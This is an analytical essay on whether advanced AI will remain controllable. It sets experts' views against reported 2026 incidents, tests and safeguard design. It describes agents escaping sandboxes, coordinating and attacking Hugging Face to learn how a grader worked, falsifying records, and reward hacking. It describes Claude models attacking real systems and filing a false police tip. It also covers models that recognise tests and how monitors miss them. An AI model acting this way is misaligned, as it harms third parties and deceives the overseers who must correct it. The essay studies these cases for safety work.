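Narayanan and Kapoor also think a superintelligence should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and that comparing it with an unaided human is misleading. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI. They accept chess as an exception, because a human partner adds almost nothing to a chess program. Where machines have to react faster than people can, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people control the whole. But their comparison assumes that the AI helping the people is trustworthy,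 which is part of what MIRI doubts.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly even if the models improve quickly. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they only replaced their steam engines. The benefits took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to reorganise factories around the assembly line and change how they hired and trained workers. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

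Organisations move even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, developed a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) presented newer tests by his team of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of its tasks, so a company could safely give it those. But it might instead fail unpredictably three times in ten at any task, and then it would be nearly useless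 without supervision. Narayanan concluded that nobody can yet build a general-purpose agent fit to do high-stakes work without human oversight.

Companies have a reason to keep people in charge of unreliable agents, but unreliability also makes an agent more dangerous if a company runs it unsupervised. Narayanan mentioned agents that had deleted companies' production data.

Slow adoption gives institutions time to prepare, but doesn't show that AI will stay controllable. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that attackers don't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt AI.

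### Control without knowing a system's goals

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods of controlling AI that fall between aligning it and letting it make its own safety decisions, and having a person approve everything it does. They expect neither extreme to be enough. A person who has to approve every action tends to start approving them without checking, and a company that does check everything may lose out to less careful competitors. Many of the methods they prefer come from computer security and from the engineering of other complex systems.

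Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order medicines. Auditors would test the agent before it started work and at intervals afterwards. Under the principle of "least privilege", the agent would have access only to what it needed, so it could see stock levels but not patients' records. Monitoring software would alert a pharmacist to any unusual order, and a circuit breaker would stop all ordering if spending passed a limit. The pharmacist could also cancel an order before the supplier shipped it.

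None of these measures requires anyone to know the agent's goals, so the hospital doesn't have to wait for a solution to alignment. But the measures fail if the agent can get around them. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but they don't consider control a solved problem. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with more capable agents if companies and governments invest enough in it, and they think extra money would achieve more if spent on control than on alignment.

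"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The paper compares it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the question.

Some experts doubt the risk of losing control of AI partly because organisations try systems out on small jobs first. A robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might take this too literally and steal them. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

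This is a convincing answer to the fear of a machine that follows instructions too literally, but less so to the fear of a deceptive one. A robot that knew it was being tested would pay for the paperclips in order to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, that AI also helps people detect it, and that developers can examine a model's internals. They add that the usefulness of examining them depends partly on how much developers invest in learning to interpret what they find.

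### People and organisations as the main danger

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks come from people and organisations that use it for their own ends. They list mass surveillance, growing inequality, the decline of the free press and large job losses in particular occupations. They point out that the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and exploitation even though its machines were under their owners' control. Better control of AI would do little about such harms, and might help a government spy on its citizens.

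Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience. Many of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would be useful however AI develops. Releasing models openly and encouraging competition are riskier. These steps would stop a few companies from gaining too much power, but *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that they could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would take them cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would probably prefer to have only a few developers, under close supervision.

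In May 2026 they defended resilience against the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of AI's economic effects but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, warns that extraordinary government powers tend to grow. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. Companies fought computer worms without restrictions on computers, by paying people to report security flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and getting better at repairing software.

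Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites. They also admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, because it requires many agencies to pass laws, find money and work together. This seriously weakens their case, because resilience protects people only if someone funds it.

The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. This is a large gap in an argument that people are the main danger, because armies are among the most dangerous users of any technology. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan listed military AI among the specific risks that need their own defences.

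### LeCun on objectives and domination

LeCun has argued for years that people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. Evolution gave that wish to social animals such as chimpanzees, which compete for rank. Orangutans are also clever, but they live mostly alone and have little reason to dominate one another. An AI system has no such evolutionary past, so LeCun thinks it would want to dominate people only if somebody designed it to. He wants engineers to build systems that choose actions by how well they satisfy the designers' objectives, including safety limits that the systems can't override.

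The break-ins of 2026 didn't change Yann LeCun's mind. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the companies, describing the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which they test agents as "leaky and horribly designed", and called the incidents "totally preventable".

Later in October, in Seoul, Yann LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and said that, with proper standards, AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. He also said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

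LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't require an urge to dominate, but the theory of instrumental convergence doesn't depend on one. An AI system might seek power only because power helps it achieve an objective that sounded harmless to its designers.

LeCun's proposal also doesn't describe the language models that companies use today, whose goals nobody writes. He told his Seoul audience that developers can fine-tune these models to avoid dangerous answers, but that is a much weaker safeguard than objectives the system can't override. He founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, and thinks AI needs a new kind of system that understands its surroundings and predicts what to do next. Even if such systems succeed, their designers may still write an objective that differs from what they want, which is the problem Wiener described in 1960.

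### Ng, Li and Hinton at Ai4

In August 2026, Ng and Li shared a stage with Hinton at Ai4, an AI conference in Las Vegas. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Hinton found it "scary" that AI systems had escaped their sandboxes and done things people didn't intend.

Ng acknowledged the security risks but objected to "the story that generative AI is becoming a separate species". He said models learn from the public internet, so they can become good at anything from school exams to cyberattacks. This would mean that a model's hacking ability comes from its training data and isn't a sign of hostility. He also accused leading AI companies of spreading fear to get laws against open-weight models.

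Li called AI "a rapidly evolving tool" and asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate. She said fear doesn't help people learn or policymakers act rationally. She didn't argue that AI should go unregulated, and gave the example of nuclear physics, in which scientists publish most of their research openly while governments strictly control uranium.

Hinton agreed that companies have complicated financial motives but drew a different lesson. He said the industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that regulation is like the brakes on a car, when it is more like the steering wheel. He also described University of Toronto research on a computer worm that uses a language model and can find new security flaws as it spreads. An ordinary worm looks for the same flaw on every computer.

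Ng has a good point about the word "species", which suggests that AI has interests opposed to ours. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides other important issues. But changing the words doesn't remove the danger Hinton described, because a worm can be dangerous without wanting to dominate anyone.

*AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) illustrates this with a worm from 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread more than he had intended, and within a day it had infected some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. A more capable program could do much more harm and still be a tool in Li's sense.

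### Four claims that people often merge

The view that AI will remain a controllable tool usually combines several claims that depend on different evidence. More capable AI could undermine some of these claims more than others.

| Claim | Example | Effect of more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't become capable enough to be dangerous | LeCun says today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity | Directly refutes it |
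| AI will have no goals of its own | LeCun says the agents did what people asked | Doesn't refute it, but makes mistakes about goals more costly |
| People can always switch AI off | 35% of Field's respondents agreed | Weakens it if AI can hide, copy itself or resist |
| Institutions will adapt | Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to demand control | Leaves less time to adapt |

Progress in 2026 has weakened the first claim most. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They had paid too little attention to its "jaggedness", meaning that a model can be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. In Seoul, LeCun said that AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software. Those are large exceptions, since AI companies use software to build their next models. Narayanan said in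 July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great leaps of scientific invention, but that already looks wrong in mathematics.

Ng expects people to keep an advantage over AI for "many decades" because they know so much about their businesses and have learned from a lifetime of conversations. Companies can reduce this advantage by letting AI agents read their messages and files, which would also give the agents more power.

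Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on the first claim, because they assume that AI's capabilities will keep growing indefinitely. Narayanan expects AI to do every task that people can specify precisely, according to an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*. People would keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, such as deciding what to do next, because unforeseen problems make that work risky to leave to a machine. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what would be left for human brains to do if AI made most of the decisions of someone like Tim Cook, Apple's longtime chief executive. If AI made nearly all of a company's decisions, managers could have the authority to overrule it without knowing when they should.

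Narayanan says his theory holds "unless and until" there is a sudden break, for instance through recursive self-improvement. In August 2026, in an essay that he and Kapoor list in *At a glance*, his team reported early evidence from two case studies that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. Amodei, by contrast, thinks AI is already speeding up its own development.

Narayanan adds that even a system that could build its own successor wouldn't automatically become a superintelligence that cures cancer, because clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. This is a good argument against expecting sudden medical breakthroughs, but it applies less to hacking, which an AI system can practise and carry out entirely on computers.

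The claim that AI has no goals of its own is harder to test. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation would grade them. Their interest in grades came from the test, not from a wish to rule humanity, but nobody had asked them to attack another company. LeCun's claim that they did exactly what people asked is true only if "what people asked" includes any means of getting a good score. A subgoal that nobody wanted was enough to cause the incident, so even if AI has no deeper goals, that is only a little reassuring.

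People can still switch off today's AI systems, but doing so may be slow and expensive. Every computer that the Morris worm infected had an off switch, yet some institutions had to disconnect from the network for days. As organisations come to depend on AI agents, it will become more expensive to stop using them. Automatic safeguards can help by acting faster than people. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new circuit breakers began to halt trading when prices fell too far. But nobody knows whether a mechanism like this would work against a system that had learned to avoid triggering it.

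Whether institutions adapt depends on their incentives and how much time they have. The 2025 essay cites self-driving cars as an encouraging example and social media as a discouraging one. Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, stayed in business, whereas Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. In social media, it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, so companies had less reason to make their products safe, and regulators were slow to act.

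By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan thought they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". But they took some comfort that the agents in the incidents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and that the public reacted fiercely anyway. This supports Barnett and colleagues' argument that people will have a chance to learn from weaker systems, provided that companies change what they do.

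### Long tasks and wide access

The best objection to this view is that companies are already giving AI agents freedom that should have come only after long testing. For years chatbots waited for a question, and even when AI became able to do hours of work, people still generally had to decide what work to give it. Mollick (2026) says in *Agency and Agents* that this is no longer always true. In *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) say competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it.

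In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that companies would keep agents under control because a badly controlled agent would make too many errors to be worth using. That may be true of a shop whose agent keeps losing its orders. But when an agent harms someone outside the company using it, the company may not have to pay for the damage.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against accidents inside AI companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so caution by hospitals and banks made no difference. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this criticism and say they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and evaluating models. Even if the average company takes decades to adopt AI, a single company that gives its agents too much access can cause an incident.

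Defenders of the tool view reply that people chose to give the agents this access and can choose differently. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and LeCun both hold OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more research on control, software that makes known methods easy to use, and standards for how AI companies are organised, which they describe as a key way to "pace the frontier". These proposals are closer to Amodei's than LeCun's scorn for Amodei might suggest.

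The reply is persuasive about who is responsible. But accidents that a careful company would have prevented still happen at careless ones, and competition gives companies a reason to be careless. The people who run AI could therefore fail to control it even if it remains controllable in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is much stronger as a claim about what people could achieve by limiting agents' access and checking their work than as a prediction that companies will do so without pressure from governments, courts or customers.

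## What tests and incidents show about control

The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control of AI. AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people would have to deploy the systems in settings that gave them the opportunity. "Propensity" here means how a system tends to behave, whatever the reason.

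Bengio and colleagues trace experts' disagreement about loss of control to disagreement about whether AI will have the capability, propensity and opportunity to cause it. All three are necessary, so an expert who firmly rejects one can dismiss the danger while accepting the other two. LeCun doubts both the capability and the propensity, Narayanan and Kapoor think companies can deny AI the opportunity, and Amodei thinks careful training can change the propensity. MIRI expects a superintelligence to have all three.

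The report's evidence ends in December 2025. Much of the important evidence since then comes from accidents at AI companies.

### Capability and the break-in at Hugging Face

By the end of 2025, researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of the abilities AI would need to escape human control, and only in laboratories. Models had disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. But agents lost track of long tasks, and Bengio and colleagues judged that agents couldn't yet work alone long enough to cause a loss of control.

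That judgement was out of date by July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed these events during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

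The agents organised themselves. One passed its notes to a second agent that had the same task and a larger computing budget, and the second agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited helpers, built shared tools or specialised in one part of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability couldn't have, even if it had run for a very long time.

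OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in one of its internal systems, where agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI repaired the weakness and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages agents had left there. After it restarted the tests on 7 July, agents were exchanging messages again within a day and regained administrator access before the week was over.

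Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues infer from the timing that something outside the group of agents shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those agents noticed that their access had failed and simply waited for it to return.

Tool theorists can point to this ending, because stopping programs and revoking access are ordinary security measures. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the incident more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argued that decades-old security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Doubters can point to how quickly the agents recovered from OpenAI's repair. People who think control is achievable with time can see the episode as a serious but survivable failure that offers lessons.

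The incident refutes the claim that AI agents are too weak to cause this kind of trouble, but it doesn't show that they could have continued against people determined to stop them. The off switch didn't end the trouble, though, because agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own computers continued after 13 July.

### The pursuit of a better score

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its exercises can't be solved using the intended flaw. Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had found a way to produce the answer to any exercise. They didn't use it, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they had found the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked.

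The agents were wrong about the grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI checked only the answers, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in anyway. At least one agent refused after reasoning that the activity was malicious.

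Tool theorists are right to stress that the agents' motive came from the test. But the agents acquired login details, computing resources and allies in pursuit of a better score, as the doubters' theory of instrumental convergence would predict. The incident provides much less evidence about whether such behaviour would grow into an attempt to rule people.

Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to gather information for the group. This fits the theory badly, because an agent that cared only about its own survival or score would not do that. But many of these agents had little to lose, since they believed the grader would disqualify them anyway. Wijk and colleagues found a general inclination to help other agents. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this might come from OpenAI having trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

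The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, all apparently small tests. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the automatic grader. Even so, a record falsified to fool a grader also misleads any person who reads it.

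The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

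### Anthropic's changing account of its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests' instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed everything around them was simulated.

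Some commentators still say the cause of the incidents "was not a model deciding to break out", as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* concluded. But in September Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim about what the models had believed, and wrote that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

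An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it recognised that it was attacking real systems, but in most re-runs it kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. It also thinks a properly isolated test would have prevented all four incidents, as a tool theorist would expect. But the configuration mistake doesn't explain why the models attacked real systems, only how they could reach them. The differences between models support Amodei's view that a model's propensity for such attacks depends on how developers train it. Doubters can answer that Anthropic, which works harder on this than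 most companies, learned of the problem only after the damage and admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a second, milder group of cases, in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed restricted or paid data, and worked around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

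Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a false tip, claiming to remember someone near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but hadn't prohibited submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

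Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", which means working around a restriction when a task can't be finished as given, according to a Korean summary (*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026)). The company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of them. This partly supports the tool theorists, but no developer can list every forbidden action in advance, and most people would know not to invent a murder witness even without instructions about forms.

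The October cases also weaken Anthropic's reassurance, given a month earlier, that such misbehaviour was unlikely when nobody had asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The models in these cases were searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. Their actions were far less serious than a break-in, but they too ignored limits to finish a task.

### Training as a cause

The best evidence for the view that control is achievable comes from an experiment on where this behaviour originates. During reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets a reward when its work passes an automatic check. If the check is faulty, the model can earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

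Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 of its own practice environments where such cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

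Faulty training can cause serious misbehaviour, and developers can remove at least some of the faults. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its practice environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It suspects this work prevented worse incidents.

MIRI could accept the experiment and draw a more pessimistic conclusion, since it shows a model acquiring a strong drive for high scores that nobody chose to give it. By spring 2026 Anthropic was also producing new environments faster than it could check them, and some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning of Mythos 5. On balance the experiment favours Amodei, because a problem with a known cause is easier to reduce, but it doesn't show that the same fixes would be enough for a system that people can no longer supervise.

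### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies usually test models one at a time, but the agents at OpenAI acted as a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on group behavior with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

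| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

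An agent that looks safe alone may therefore behave very differently in a team. This supports the doubters' argument that passing a test proves little about new conditions. It also complicates the tool theorists' reliance on checking agents' work, because a third of the agents that saw the rejected code cheated even though the reviewer caught nearly every cheat.

Other results are more encouraging. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating when the record didn't already contain an accepted cheat. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Cheating also didn't always persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, but a fresh agent that took over with only written notes was not much more likely to cheat than usual. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents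 followed the rule on their second problem.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one that the record had accepted. This suggests that better training works, though the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

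These experiments can't show how often cheating starts on its own in real companies, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a broken test. They do suggest that testing agents together, where they can see one another's work, is an inexpensive precaution.

### Safeguards that developers had switched off

Bengio and colleagues divide opportunity into three parts: how important the systems around an AI are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. In the summer's incidents, the developers had placed AIs among important systems and given them wide reach and broad permissions, partly by mistake and partly on purpose.

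OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a different model, a research system that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic's models also ran without their usual safeguards. Testers remove safeguards because filters would keep them from seeing what a model can do.

The incidents are therefore poor evidence about the products customers use. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The separate filters in its coding tool would have blocked two of them. Tool theorists can fairly say that the safeguards didn't fail, because they weren't switched on.

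Testing conditions only partly excuse a loss of control. Developers test each new model before they know what it can do, so their most capable systems regularly run with the fewest restraints. Kok Tin Gan, who heads the security firm NyxLab, told PBS that the issue is increasingly which powers AI agents have and which of their actions need approval. His point applies to AI laboratories at least as much as to their customers.

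Anthropic now wants testers to isolate the environment, confirm that every exercise has a solution, tell the model explicitly what it must not touch, and run a monitor that can stop the model immediately. These measures are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. But another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that nothing was real.

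Isolation also has limits. Anthropic's models went through a connection that someone had left open, but OpenAI's escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A tool theorist can explain Anthropic's incidents almost entirely by carelessness. OpenAI's are harder to explain that way, though after 4 July the company had reason to be more careful than it was.

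### Better results and models that recognise tests

Tests can prevent trouble when a company acts on the results. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had done worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within its authorised tasks and on another of honestly reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

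OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 supports Amodei's argument that developers can hold back a model when something looks wrong. Tool theorists can cite it as an example of an institution adapting after a scare. A doubter would notice that the newer model was less trustworthy than the one before it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. The episode shows that tests can catch a model that misbehaves openly, but not how many models pass by behaving well only during the test.

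Anthropic's test results have improved. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on older tests in which models had resorted to blackmail.

The largest improvement came in a test that used a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This comparison somewhat favors Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic's September assessment describes Mythos 5 as unusually bad. At a 3.1% rate, an agent that met ten independent situations like these would still have a 27% chance of crossing the boundary at least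 once (1 − 0.969¹⁰).

Evaluation awareness makes all these figures harder to interpret. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests. However, a model can consider the possibility without believing it, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test might have behaved equally well without that suspicion.

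Suppose a model recognises 96 of every 100 tests as tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in three of the other four. Its overall rate of misbehaviour would be only 3%. When it thought the situation was real, the rate would be 75%, and that is the rate that would matter after release. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time everywhere would get the same test score, so the score alone can't distinguish between the two.

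Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so some of that 30% may not reflect a willingness to cause real harm. But Mythos 5 made the same statement while attacking real organisations, so developers can't assume that a model which calls its targets simulated wouldn't attack real ones.

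The improvement supports those who think control is achievable, because test awareness alone is unlikely to explain every gain across different tests. But doubters are right that a low score is weakest as evidence about the systems that worry them, since those would be the best at detecting tests. The other camps often neglect the tool theorists' answer, which is that restricted permissions work the same way whether or not a model detects that it is being tested, provided it can't get around them.

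### Findings that would change minds

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies address the cause.

People who doubt that advanced AI can be controlled should worry less if several generations of increasingly capable models behaved as well in ordinary use as in tests. The most convincing evidence would be records of real work in which nearly all agents stopped and reported the problem when they had an impossible task, a chance to cheat and no sign that anyone was watching. MIRI could still argue that a superintelligence might behave differently, but it would have to explain why a tendency to cheat that kept shrinking as models improved would suddenly return.

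People who expect control to come with time should lose confidence if misbehaviour grows with capability despite more safety work. GPT-6.1 Astra is one such case, but a single case doesn't establish a trend. It would be a worse sign if a model passed every test for recklessness and then did harm in a way nobody had thought to test, and another model did the same after developers had fixed the first problem. They should gain confidence if cleaning up the practice environments also reduces misbehaviour in situations those environments never covered.

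For tool theorists, the important comparison is between careless and careful companies. If incidents nearly disappeared wherever developers isolated their agents, limited their permissions and monitored them live, those of summer 2026 would look like failures of management. Tool theorists should reconsider if an agent broke out despite all those precautions, especially if it then hid from people or resisted being shut down.

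## Whether safeguards can keep malicious users out

Limiting an AI agent's permissions and monitoring its actions can prevent accidents, but these measures help much less when the person instructing it wants to cause harm. To prevent misuse, developers have to refuse malicious users without also refusing the far larger number of honest users, who often ask for the same things.

Experts disagree about how well safeguards can keep malicious users out. Amodei thinks good safeguards on the models can prevent most misuse. Others expect safeguards to delay misuse only until similar models become available without them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen whatever an attacker might target, for example by fixing software flaws faster.

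### The path of a harmful request

Someone who wants an AI model's help breaking into a hospital's computers first needs an account. The company may check their identity and reserve the most dangerous features for customers it has vetted. These checks deter people who don't want to give their names, and they help the police after a crime. They don't stop dishonest employees of trusted customers or people with convincing false identities. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigations found that major Chinese AI developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities.

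If the man gets an account, the model may still refuse him. Developers use human ratings to train the model both to be helpful and to decline certain requests. They also attack their own models and train them to resist. Refusals work best against people who ask openly for something harmful. But in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues note that developers still struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for every situation. For example, the hospital's security staff might ask exactly the same question as the man in order to find and repair the weakness.

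Filters are separate programs that examine requests, answers or both. Some also examine the model's written reasoning or its internal calculations. A filter on answers can catch harmful text even when the request looked innocent. Filters have trouble with material that is useful to both attackers and defenders. Stricter filters will stop more criminals, but they will also block more chemists, nurses and programmers, who may switch to a competitor.

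An AI company can also review how people use their accounts and ban those who misuse them. Monitoring may reveal a pattern that no single request would show, such as forty harmless-looking questions about one hospital's network. Its main weakness is that a malicious user may get what they want before anyone reviews the account. After a ban, they may also return under another name.

Developers combine these measures because each has gaps, a strategy known as defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. Their last slice is societal resilience, which here would include the hospital's offline backups.

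### What ten attempts can do

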